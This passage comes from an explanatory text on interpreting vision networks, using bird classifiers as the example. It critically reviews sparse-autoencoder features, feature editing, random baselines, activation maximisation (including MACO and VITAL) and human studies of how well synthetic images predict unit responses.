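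Stevens and colleagues then searched the DINOv2 features for a counterpart and found one that also responded to the Brazilian images. When they ranked the ImageNet photographs by its response, the top ones showed lamps, so they concluded that the feature does not reliably detect Brazilian symbols. Someone who had looked only at the Brazilian images might have called it a Brazil feature.

When a search starts from a handful of photographs and covers thousands of features, it will nearly always find one that responds to all of them, whatever else that feature responds to. A search for a plumage feature that starts from a few photographs of blue birds may therefore find one that also responds to things other than plumage.

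The lamps do not establish the feature's meaning either. A ranking always puts something at the top, even if the dataset contains nothing that the feature responds to strongly. ImageNet's categories are mostly objects and animals, so lamps might be the closest match it contains. Comparing the response strengths would help. If the lamps excite the feature far more than the flag does, "Brazil" is wrong. If they excite it far less, ImageNet may lack the images needed to identify the feature.

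CUB contains only photographs of birds, so every unit looks like a bird unit there. If a channel responds to any saturated blue, its top photographs in CUB would show blue birds, while those in ImageNet might show cars and swimming pools. A researcher who wants to claim that a unit responds to blue plumage, and not just to blue, needs to include photographs of other blue things in the ranking.

### Two features on the same feathers

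A larger dataset does not help to tell which of two properties a feature responds to when both occur together in every photograph. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two sparse features that have nearly identical top photographs and respond to the same areas of plumage in them. One is tied to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density, but the top photographs do not reveal this difference.

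Gu and colleagues therefore change the strength of one feature and turn the result back into an image. They start with a pretrained vision transformer and train a sparse autoencoder on the patch activations in its second-to-last layer. They then edit the activations of each selected patch:

h′(p) = h(p) + (γ − 1) × z(p, k) × w(k)

Here h(p) is the vector of original activations for patch p, z(p, k) is the activation of feature k in that patch, and w(k) is the feature's direction, taken from the decoder. The factor γ scales the feature's strength, so 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature and 2 doubles it. If the feature has an activation of 5 in a patch, doubling it adds 5 × w(k), and removing it subtracts the same amount.

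The formula adds a change to the original activations instead of replacing them with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, x̂, because x̂ contains small errors that would show up in the picture and look like effects of the edit. Gu and colleagues also leave most of the photograph unedited, changing only the smallest set of patches that accounts for at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches.

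The edited activations then pass through the rest of the transformer. A separate network, which others had already trained for this task, converts the resulting activations into an image. The researcher compares a version of the photograph with the feature turned down to one with it turned up.

Gu and colleagues describe a feature whose top photographs show birds with pale tail feathers. Judging by those photographs and some low-activating ones, the feature could represent the tail's colour, its pose, its prominence or whether the bird is flying. When they turned the feature up, the tail became brighter and closer to white. This is much better evidence that the feature represents tail colour than the top photographs are.

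It is not evidence that training on bird species created the feature, because Gu and colleagues did not fine-tune the transformers to name birds.

The method also works, less directly, for the class token, an extra list of numbers in which many vision transformers gather information about the whole photograph and which classifiers often use to make their decision. The image-drawing network cannot use this list, so Gu and colleagues find which patch features most affect a given class-token feature, combine their directions and edit the patches along the combined direction. Turning up one class-token feature changed a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots.

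When Gu and colleagues traced three class-token features back to patch features, the same patch feature scored highest each time. It was most active in the background, and they interpret it as a sign that an object is present elsewhere in the picture. A class-token feature that seems to represent neck colour may therefore also depend on patches that contain no neck, which a name based on colour would miss.

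### Predicting which photograph excites a feature more

A name or set of pictures that explains a feature should help someone predict how the feature will respond to new photographs. Gu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and transformer, using five pairs of new photographs per feature. The transformer represented the two photographs in each pair similarly overall, but the feature responded to one less than 15% as strongly as to the other. The language model GPT-5.6-Terra received some form of explanation and had to pick the photograph with the stronger response. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

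These are the percentages of correct answers for features from the transformer DINOv3:

| Explanation | CUB | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 59.0 | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Top photographs | 64.3 | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Top photographs and edited images | 65.4 | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Top and low-activating photographs | 70.3 | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of picture | 71.4 | 74.8 | 76.2 |

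On CUB, the top photographs alone, which are the evidence most papers rely on, gave 64.3%, not far above guessing. Adding low-activating photographs raised this to 70.3%. A row of white-tailed birds, for example, is more informative beside a row of similar birds that don't activate the feature. Including these photographs takes almost no extra work, because the ranking that finds the top photographs also finds the bottom ones.

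The edited images raised accuracy on CUB by a further 1.1 points, or about 55 of the 5,000 pairs. That gain alone would be weak evidence, but adding the edited images to the other pictures improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and transformer, and lowered it slightly in the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3. Gu and colleagues note that the ImageNet categories are coarser, which makes it easier to pick the right photograph without the edits.

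Written descriptions did worse than the top photographs for every combination of dataset and transformer, although the same language model had written them from those photographs. In a smaller test on NABirds, pictures of all three kinds gave 72.9%, and a one-sentence description based on those pictures gave 67.1%. A short label such as "white tail" therefore loses some of the information in the pictures, and often only the label appears in a paper's conclusion.

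Gu and colleagues also tried an overlap score like Network Dissection's, using another model to locate the region a description refers to. The score stayed between 0.232 and 0.248 whichever pictures the description came from. An overlap score measures location, so it can hardly distinguish the colour of a tail from its texture or pose.

The test used a language model as the judge, and people might do better or worse with the same pictures. Gu and colleagues left out features with more than 20% of their activation in the background, so the results do not cover the features most likely to be shortcut cues.

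The edits are unreliable too. Gu and colleagues fed the edited images back into the transformer to check whether pictures meant to show more of a feature excited that feature more, and whether pictures meant to show less excited it less. This happened for only 64.4% of edits to patch features and 87.0% of edits to class-token features. Gu and colleagues attribute the failures to the limits of current sparse autoencoders and image-drawing networks. Anyone who names a feature from such a picture should first run the same check on it.

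Naming a feature correctly doesn't show whether the network uses it to decide on a species. Stevens and colleagues tested this for a feature they called "blue feathers" by suppressing it in a photograph of a Blue Jay and checking the prediction.

### Checking names against labelled plumage

Klotz and colleagues checked sparse features against the attribute labels in CUB. They trained sparse autoencoders on whole-image activations from CLIP and DINOv2. For each attribute, they looked for the feature that was active on the same photographs that carried the label. They measured the match with the F1 score:

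F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's active photographs that have the attribute. Recall is the share of the photographs with the attribute on which the feature is active. If a feature is active on 100 photographs, and 60 of them are among the 200 labelled "blue wing", precision is 0.6, recall is 0.3 and F1 is 0.4. A row of top photographs gives an impression of precision but not of recall, because it leaves out the 140 "blue wing" photographs that the feature missed.

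Klotz and colleagues also allowed groups of up to three features to represent one attribute, because a sparse autoencoder may split an attribute across several features. The groups matched the labels better than single features did. But for the CLIP activations, all the groups matched them much less well than a probe did, a probe being a simple classifier trained on the activations to test whether an attribute can be read from them. The activations contained information about the attributes that no small group of features captured, so failing to find a feature for blue plumage is poor evidence that a network has not learned the colour.

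A feature can match an attribute well even if it responds to something else that occurs with that attribute. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as turning a plain breast spotted, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. If the matches are right, this edit should switch on the features matched to "spotted" and switch off those matched to "plain".

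For one common type of sparse autoencoder, as the dictionary grew from 128 to 2,048 features, the match with the labels improved, but the response to the edited birds peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary offers more candidates, so it is more likely to contain a feature whose activation correlates with an attribute without depending on it. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

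### Readable features without learning

A feature that is easy to name may not reflect anything the network has learned. Comparisons with random networks raise this doubt, as they did for feature maps.

Klotz and colleagues compared their trained sparse autoencoders with one whose weights were random, using activations from the same trained image network for both. On CUB, two established scores meant to show whether a feature has a single meaning hardly differed between the two versions. One of these, the monosemanticity score, measures how similar the photographs that activate a feature are to one another. But the random version was clearly worse at matching the CUB labels, and its response to the edited birds dropped to almost nothing.

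Chiaburu and colleagues found that the usual scores disagree with one another. They adapted a test from language models, in which a language model is prompted once to describe a feature and again to predict the feature's activations from that description. The test score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. On CUB, the sparse autoencoder with the best monosemanticity score, 0.106, scored only 0.16 on this test, while the one with the best test score, 0.35, had a monosemanticity score of 0.015. A single score is therefore not enough to show that a paper's features are easy to interpret.

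The most thorough comparisons with random weights come from language models. Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 for how well a description predicts a feature's activity, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones. If the same is true of bird photographs, a widespread colour such as brown is more likely to get its own feature than a rare patch of violet.

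In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting features were often about as easy to describe as those from a trained model, but they were simpler. At every layer of the random models, features tended to respond to one particular word or word fragment, while the later layers of the trained model had features that covered a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves, or that the random network adds such structure itself.

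The same could well happen with photographs, since an untrained network passes on much of their colour and can even locate a bird by its texture. A sparse autoencoder trained on such a network might then find a tidy feature for blue. The random language models produced simple features like this, so a colour feature needs a random baseline more than a feature for a particular species does. Researchers can test this by randomising the image network's weights, training the same sparse autoencoder on its activations and looking for the feature again, which takes little compute by the standards of the field.

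### Whether another run finds the same feature

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and a different start can lead to a different dictionary of features. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed. They matched features across runs as well as possible and measured how closely their directions agreed, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The average was about 0.5 for a common type of sparse autoencoder. In one example, the second most important feature for recognising rabbits in one run had no close counterpart in another, where the best match scored only 0.58.

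Fel and colleagues take the average to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the features survive and half are new. An average of 0.5 could also come from features that all agree halfway, but results from language models support a split into two groups. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that each feature either had a close counterpart in the other run or matched only a fairly unrelated one. In a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features, only 30% had a close counterpart.

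A convincing name does not show whether a feature recurs across runs. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865), but its agreement with its best match in another run was only 0.10. On average, though, features that recurred in more runs were easier to describe.

Fel and colleagues proposed a remedy, which is to build every direction in the dictionary as a weighted average of real activations. Their sparse autoencoders then agreed much better from run to run. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced this agreement to the starting point. The new method begins every run with the same dictionary, so the runs agree perfectly before training starts. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the experiment with DINOv2 activations for photographs of rabbits, and measured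 the distance between dictionaries, where 0 means identical:

| Sparse autoencoder | Distance between two runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, random starting dictionaries | 0.433 |
| Fel and colleagues' method | 0.243 |
| Ordinary, same starting dictionary | 0.068 |

The ordinary version agreed best once it had the same starting dictionary, so the weighted averages did not cause the agreement. The experiment covers one class of photographs and one set of training options, but its logic applies widely. If two runs start with the same dictionary and reach the same result, their agreement is little evidence that the result came from the data. Showing that a plumage feature is more than an accident of one run requires varying the starting dictionary.

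A feature that doesn't reappear in another training run may still reflect something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature had a counterpart in another run about 75% of the time. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones.

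Together, however, the unstable features covered much the same set of directions in every run, so they were not pure noise. Each run divided that set differently. In a bird network, for example, one run might have separate features for pale and dark blue, and another for glossy and matt blue. Neither pair would appear in the other run, although both describe the same blue plumage.

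## Synthetic images that maximise a unit's activation

If all the blue birds in a dataset have the same kind of beak, the photographs that activate a unit most strongly cannot show whether it responds to the colour or the beak. Activation maximisation computes a new image, pixel by pixel, that makes the unit respond as strongly as possible, without using the dataset. If the result is a patch of blue with no beak, the unit seems to respond to the colour. But some of the colour in a synthetic image comes from the method, and in most experiments people predicted a unit's responses better from ordinary photographs than from synthetic images.

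### Changing the picture instead of the weights

Training changes a network's weights to suit the photographs. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture. The program starts with random noise and calculates, for each pixel value, how quickly the unit's response would rise if that value rose slightly. Together, these rates form the gradient. The program then moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the response, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times:

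x(t + 1) = x(t) + η × ∂a/∂x

Here x(t) is the picture after t steps, a is the unit's response, ∂a/∂x is the gradient and η is the size of the step.

The one-pixel filter for blue described earlier, with weights of −0.5 for red, −0.5 for green and 1 for blue, makes a simple example. As long as its response is above zero, the gradient equals these three weights. With a step size of 0.1 and colour values kept between 0 and 1, a slightly bluish grey pixel changes as follows:

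| Steps | Red, green, blue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 |

The blue wing in the earlier example gave a response of 0.55, which the pixel's response exceeds by the fourth step. The pixel ends up a purer blue than either the wing or the sky. The picture correctly shows that blue is the colour that excites the channel, but it doesn't show that the channel also responds to the sky. Pixels that start with a negative total never change, because the ReLU is flat there. The finished picture would therefore be blue, speckled with leftover noise.

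The program can raise other quantities in the same way. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which made the method popular, lists a single cell of a feature map, a whole channel, a whole layer and the score for a class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used whole channels for most of their pictures. For classes, they got better pictures by raising the score than by raising the probability that the network computes from all the scores. One explanation they mention is that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely. Raising the probability of an Indigo Bunting might then mostly remove features of a Blue Grosbeak from the picture.

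A synthetic image that raises a species score is some evidence about the use claim, because it contains visual features that push the decision towards that species. However, synthetic images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so the same features may matter much less in a photograph of a bird.

### Keeping the picture recognisable

For a unit deep in a network, the plain method rarely produces an image as simple as a patch of blue. Olah and colleagues found that it fills the image with noise and fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the unit. They do not fully understand why, but suspect pooling layers and filters that skip positions, which both create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

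One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the response, so that the program maximises

a(x) − λ × R(x)

where R(x) measures some unnatural property of the picture and λ sets how much it counts. A common choice for R(x) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the picture slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both remove noise, but they also discourage real edges and fine detail. A unit that responds to finely barred brown feathers might then give a smooth brown picture, and a reader would take it for a colour unit.

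Another remedy is to randomly shift, rotate or resize the picture slightly before each step, so that a pattern grows only if it still activates the unit after such changes. Olah and colleagues shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They repeated this for 2,560 steps.

The most lifelike pictures come from searching only among the images that a separate network, trained to generate realistic images, can produce. Olah and colleagues warn that this makes it unclear which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator. For example, a generator trained on bird photographs would probably add a beak and a branch even if the unit responded only to blue.

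Every restraint involves a trade-off. If it is weak, the picture may not resemble anything real. Strengthening it makes the picture more realistic, but also brings back features that merely happen to occur together in real photographs, which the method was supposed to avoid.

### How much of the colour comes from the method

Olah and colleagues also stored the picture as a set of waves instead of pixels, which is called a Fourier encoding. The waves range from broad ones that span the whole image to fine ones a few pixels wide, and the program scales them so that all have equal energy. Steps of equal size then change broad areas more than fine detail, which reduces the noise.

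Colour needs a separate treatment. In photographs, the red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together, since a brightly lit area is high in all three and a shadow is low in all three. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training photographs and replaced red, green and blue with three new values that vary independently. The conversion back to ordinary colours is

colour = L × c, with L × Lᵀ = Σ

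Here c holds the new values, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the ordinary colours. The Cholesky decomposition writes Σ as the product of a triangular matrix, L, and its transpose. A plain gradient step in the new values changes the ordinary colours by η × Σ × g, where g is the gradient with respect to the ordinary colours.

For example, suppose an image has only two colours, red and blue, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A unit that responds to brightness has the gradient (1, 1), and a unit that responds to blue minus red has the gradient (−1, 1).

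| Unit | Step in ordinary colours | Step with the new encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | (1, 1) | (1.9, 1.9) |
| Blue minus red | (−1, 1) | (−0.1, 0.1) |

In ordinary colours, the two steps are equally large. With the new encoding, the step in brightness is 19 times as large as the step in colour, although neither unit has changed. Olah and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the steps, so the real ratio would differ. But with an encoding based on photographs, common variations in colour will generally build up faster than rare ones. A saturated violet could take much longer to appear than a change from light to dark.

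The encoding still allows every colour. Olah and colleagues explain that it leaves the best possible picture unchanged but alters the path the search takes, so the search may end at a different local maximum. Their pictures with and without the encoding look quite different. They could not tell whether the encoding only speeds up the search or also constrains the result. Either way, a reader cannot assume that the colours in the finished picture directly show what the unit responds to.

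Colours can also be arbitrary because a unit may respond equally to a red and a blue version of the same pattern. The starting noise and the encoding then determine which one appears. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) made synthetic images for a vision transformer and saw phantom objects in them. They interpret these objects as a sign that the network responds in much the same way whatever the hue, and suggest that the random alterations commonly made to training photographs explain this.

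A method can also add colours that no photograph would contain. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) gives the example of a synthetic dog, made with an earlier method, in which blue and yellow dominate.

A researcher can test whether the colour in a synthetic image matters by changing it and measuring the channel's activation again. If a blue image gives an activation of 10 and a grey version still gives 9, the colour hardly matters. If the grey version gives 1, the channel depends on the colour, at least in this picture. Repeating the search from different noise, with and without the colour encoding, would show whether the blue recurs. Few figures include such a test, though it takes only a few extra runs.

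### What photographs can miss

Synthetic images are useful because they can separate what excites a unit from what merely occurs with it. Olah and colleagues describe a channel whose synthetic image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. They then generated several images at once, adding a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the channel responds mostly to fur texture. The photographs that excited the channel were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

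A channel could be misread as a bird detector in the same way. If its first synthetic image has blue feathers and a beak, but several varied images keep the blue and lose the beak, the colour better explains the channel's activation. However, Olah and colleagues found that rewarding variety can introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

Synthetic images can also contain something the top photographs lack. *Feature Visualization* includes a channel that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit that responds to flowers. None of its top nine photographs contains flowers, but its synthetic images partly show them.

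Because the method needs no particular photographs, researchers can apply it to the same channel before and after fine-tuning.

### A check on how the network processes the picture

If a synthetic image explains how a network recognises a class, the network should process it much as it processes photographs of that class. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on Inception-V1, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They used the units in its last layer because each stands for one known class. They picked ten classes at random and made ten synthetic images for each with the method of Olah and colleagues.

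They then recorded the activations in every layer for the synthetic images and for photographs. To compare two pictures in a layer, they ranked the activations for each picture and calculated how well the two rankings agreed (the Spearman correlation). Three averages matter in each layer:

- r(same), for two photographs of the same class
- r(different), for photographs of two different classes
- r(synthetic), for a synthetic image and a photograph of its class

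From these they calculated a score:

similarity = (r(synthetic) − r(different)) / (r(same) − r(different))

The score is 1 if the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of an unrelated class do. If the three averages in a layer were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.21, in the order of the list, the score would be (0.21 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1.

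The similarity stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of Inception-V1 and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, a synthetic image of a class produced activations about as similar to those for photographs of that class as a photograph of something else did. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic images of this kind do not explain how the network processes photographs.

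They do not object to differences in the earliest layers, where a synthetic image might reasonably contain different edges and textures. But the mismatch continued into layers that researchers usually describe as responding to parts of objects, where it is harder to excuse. For claims about colour, the early mismatch matters too, because colour-selective units are common in shallow layers. A blue synthetic image could raise a species score through early activations that no photograph of the species produces.

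A reviewer asked whether the synthetic images failed only because they look so unlike the photographs used in training. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other collections of photographs, including NINCO, which contains none of the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activations than a synthetic image and an ImageNet photograph of its class did. Unfamiliar subject matter alone therefore does not explain the result.

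The score exaggerates small differences in layers where photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than photographs of different classes. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where that gap was below 0.01. The test also covers only last-layer units, for ten classes in one network. Synthetic images of a channel halfway through the network might do better, since they have fewer layers to pass through, but the experiment did not test this.

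Passing the test would not make an image trustworthy either. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which all cows stand on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass but its synthetic image shows realistic cows on grass, the image would pass, and a reader would mistake the unit for a cow detector.

### Two units with the same maximum

Even a perfect synthetic image would identify only the picture that excites a unit most. Two units can share that picture and still respond differently to most photographs. Suppose units A and B both have responses between 0 and 1:

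| Picture | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated blue (the maximum) | 1 | 1 |
| Plain yellow (the minimum) | 0 | 0 |
| Blue bird among leaves | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Brown bird against a dark background | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the search finds the true maximum, it produces the same blue picture for both units. The picture doesn't show that unit B also responds to dark backgrounds. For someone using it to predict a unit's response to the brown bird, the guess with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, which is off by 0.4 for both units.

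Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assume that the viewer knows the picture with the highest response, the picture with the lowest response and both values. The viewer may use any rule at all to predict the responses to other pictures. For every rule and every unit, there is another unit with the same two pictures and values for which the rule's largest error is at least

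(highest response − lowest response) / 2

A viewer who always guesses the midpoint can guarantee an error no larger than this without looking at the pictures. So seeing the two extremes doesn't let the viewer guarantee a smaller error.

The proof follows a path from the image that minimises activation to the image that maximises it, using two units that share both images. One unit rises to its maximum in the first half of the path and stays there. The other stays at its minimum in the first half and rises in the second. At the midpoint, one unit is at its maximum and the other at its minimum, so the same prediction for both is wrong by at least half the range for at least one of them. Neural networks can represent both units. The result still holds if the viewer only wants to know whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

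Even if the viewer knows that the unit's response is a convex function (one that curves upwards everywhere), the unavoidable error falls only from half to a quarter of the range. Geirhos and colleagues could guarantee exact predictions only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

The theorem describes the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces pairs like A and B. The theorem is also not a reason to prefer top photographs, because a few photographs with the highest responses leave the rest of the function just as uncertain. To detect unit B's second behaviour, someone has to look at photographs that the unit responds to less strongly, or deliberately include dark backgrounds.

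Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthetic images depict unrelated things, while its responses to photographs stay almost exactly the same.

### How well people predict a unit's responses

The theorem is consistent with people doing well on the units found in real networks, so researchers have tested this with several groups of volunteers. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, gave people two photographs and asked which one excites a channel of Inception-V1 more. One was among those with the highest responses in an ImageNet test collection, and the other was among those with the lowest.

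People saw either synthetic images, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or other photographs that produced extreme responses in the channel. In the main version, they saw nine images that activate the channel most and nine that activate it least, while in a control condition they saw no examples. Guessing would be right half the time.

In the first experiment, with 10 people, synthetic images clearly helped, but photographs helped more. People also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people found a larger gap. Experts in neural networks did no better than beginners, and channels chosen because they looked easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones.

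Borowski and colleagues argue that people mostly want to know how a network responds to photographs, which is certainly true of a bird classifier. They are answering the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage over synthetic images as a guide to other photographs.

The task was also easy because the two photographs usually differed in many ways. If one showed a blue bird and the other a plate of food, someone could choose correctly without knowing whether the channel responds to blue, feathers or birds. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore used two copies of the same photograph, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered up. In one copy, the square was placed where it left the channel's response lowest, and in the other, where it left the response highest. People had to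 choose the copy that produced the higher response.

This is a direct test of the claim that synthetic images isolate causes. If they do, they should help people recognise which part of a photograph matters. The experiment used 50 online participants for each type of guide. The table gives the percentages of correct answers in both studies:

| Task and guide | Synthetic images | Photographs | No guide |
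|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82 | 92 | Near 50 |
| Second experiment, nine highest and nine lowest | 72 | 91 | Not tested |
| Second experiment, one highest | 64 | 73 | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered squares | 67 | 66–67 | 60 |

In the test with covered squares, synthetic images raised accuracy by only 7 percentage points compared with having no guide, and photographs did about as well. Neither a mixture of the two nor photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch did any better. Choosing the copy that left the main object visible, without looking at any guide, gave the right answer 63% of the time. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so the participants' carelessness does not explain their low scores.

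Results varied a lot between channels. One of the easier channels seemed to respond to something yellow and black, which stood out in both the guide and the test photographs. That suggests people can recognise a distinctive colour pattern. But covering a square hides colour, texture and shape together, so a correct answer does not show that they identified the colour as the cause.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger and newer networks are easier to understand. They returned to the task with two different photographs and used it on 767 units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. People guided by photographs were right about 80% of the time for every network. Synthetic images were less helpful for all seven convolutional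 networks. The researchers made none for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception-V1.

One network had been trained to resist tiny changes to a picture that are designed to fool a classifier. Its synthetic images were significantly more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, though photographs still helped more.

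Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a slightly harder version of the test on two of the networks. They replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones at the 99th percentile, so the strongly activating photograph still produced a higher activation than about 99% of the dataset. Accuracy fell close to guessing with synthetic images as a guide, and it also fell sharply with photographs.

In CUB, 1% of the photographs is about 118, roughly as many as there are of two species. A synthetic image that helps people predict a plumage unit's response only to the most extreme 1% of photographs would be of little use for the other 198 species.

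Some units may be easier to understand because their responses follow a simpler function. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with the data on 84 units of Inception-V1 by measuring how much the gradient changed direction during the first steps of the search. Units with smaller changes tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But a second measure, which compared the whole path of the search with a straight line, had no significant relation to people's accuracy.

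### Using the images to explore

Olah and colleagues described the method as one building block among several and wrote that it would not give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise researchers to use synthetic images for exploration, not confirmation, and always to combine them with other methods, including photographs from the dataset.

In a bird classifier, a blue synthetic image is a good reason to investigate whether a channel responds to blue plumage. Synthetic images might also suggest a colour that nobody had considered, or show that a supposed plumage unit also responds to cars. A paper that claims the channel detects blue plumage still needs measured responses to photographs.

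### More natural images

Other researchers have tried to improve the images themselves. Fel, Boissin and colleagues found that the older method fails on large modern networks because it puts far more energy into fine detail than photographs contain. Their method, MACO, again describes the picture as a set of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets its position. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and changes only the phases:

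x = F⁻¹(r × e^(iφ))

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into a picture. The choice is based on experiments in which people relied more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects. Fixing the magnitudes also prevents the search from filling the picture with fine noise. Fixing them separately for each colour limits how much that colour's strength can vary across the picture, so photographs influence the colours here too.

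Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the older method on three networks, using pictures made for 500 ImageNet classes. One measure was the FID, the distance between a set of synthetic images and a set of photographs, as another network represents them. A lower FID is better, and MACO's was lower on all three networks, for example 231 compared with 250 on a vision transformer called FlexiViT. The researchers also gave the pictures to six other classifiers, which identified the intended class in 48% to 97% of MACO's images and 20% to 64% of the older method's, depending on the networks.

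These results show that the images look more typical of their class, but not that they explain the network. If a network identifies gulls by the water behind them, an accurate synthetic image would contain water, and other classifiers might not recognise a gull in it. Fel and colleagues similarly warn that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well, and that an image may have to look unnatural to reveal a misleading cue the network has learned.

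Their own measurements also show that the more natural picture is much further from the maximum that the method is supposed to find. In a test on FlexiViT, the full method reached a class score of 5.1. Without its random crops and added noise, the score rose to 11.7, but the FID worsened from 211 to 325.

The best evidence that more natural images are also more informative comes from an experiment by Fel and colleagues, who analysed the answers of 174 participants. Participants chose between two copies of a photograph with different parts covered. Compared with having no guide, MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer when a mask hid the less important areas, and multiplied them by 2.5 without the mask. Images made with the older method gave no significant improvement over no guide.

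However, the experiment did not include photographs as a guide, so it cannot show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found. All the units also stood for whole classes, such as peacock or broccoli. Someone who recognises a peacock in the picture has a much easier task because they already know what peacocks look like, but a channel in the middle of a bird network has no such familiar name.

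VITAL tries to make the synthetic image's activations resemble those of real photographs, rather than maximising the unit's response. The reference photographs are random examples of the class being visualised or, for a channel inside the network, the cropped patches of photographs that activate it most. In each of a few layers, VITAL sorts each channel's activations for the synthetic image and for the references, then adjusts the image to reduce the average squared difference between the two sorted lists.

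Suppose a channel gives 0, 0, 0 and 4 in the four cells of a reference photograph. A synthetic image that repeats the same pattern everywhere gives 4 in all four, so its error is (16 + 16 + 16 + 0) / 4 = 12. An image with the pattern in any one cell, and only that cell, has an error of 0. Minimising this error therefore discourages the repetition that makes many synthetic images hard to read.

Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL on convolutional networks and vision transformers. They report that its images are more understandable than those from MACO and other methods, both on automatic measures and in tests with people. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make an image for a class, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, and two to three minutes to make one for a channel inside the network. Like the other methods, VITAL has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

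VITAL images can mislead about whether a channel responds to plumage colour. If the reference patches for a channel all show blue feathers, an image that matches their activations will tend to be blue, even if the channel responds only to the texture. Görgün and colleagues describe the same general problem with grass, which appears in many photographs of birds. They reduce it by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response. Whether this removes the blue depends on how well the program can trace that response back through the network.

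## Heat maps that trace a response back to parts of the photograph

A heat map estimates which parts of a particular photograph of a bird led to a unit's response or a species score, whereas a synthetic image suggests only what could excite the unit. Some methods send a signal backwards through the layers, while others cover part of the photograph and measure how the response or score changes. Both kinds of method give only a location, which is less certain than the overlay makes it look.

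### Sending a response back to the pixels

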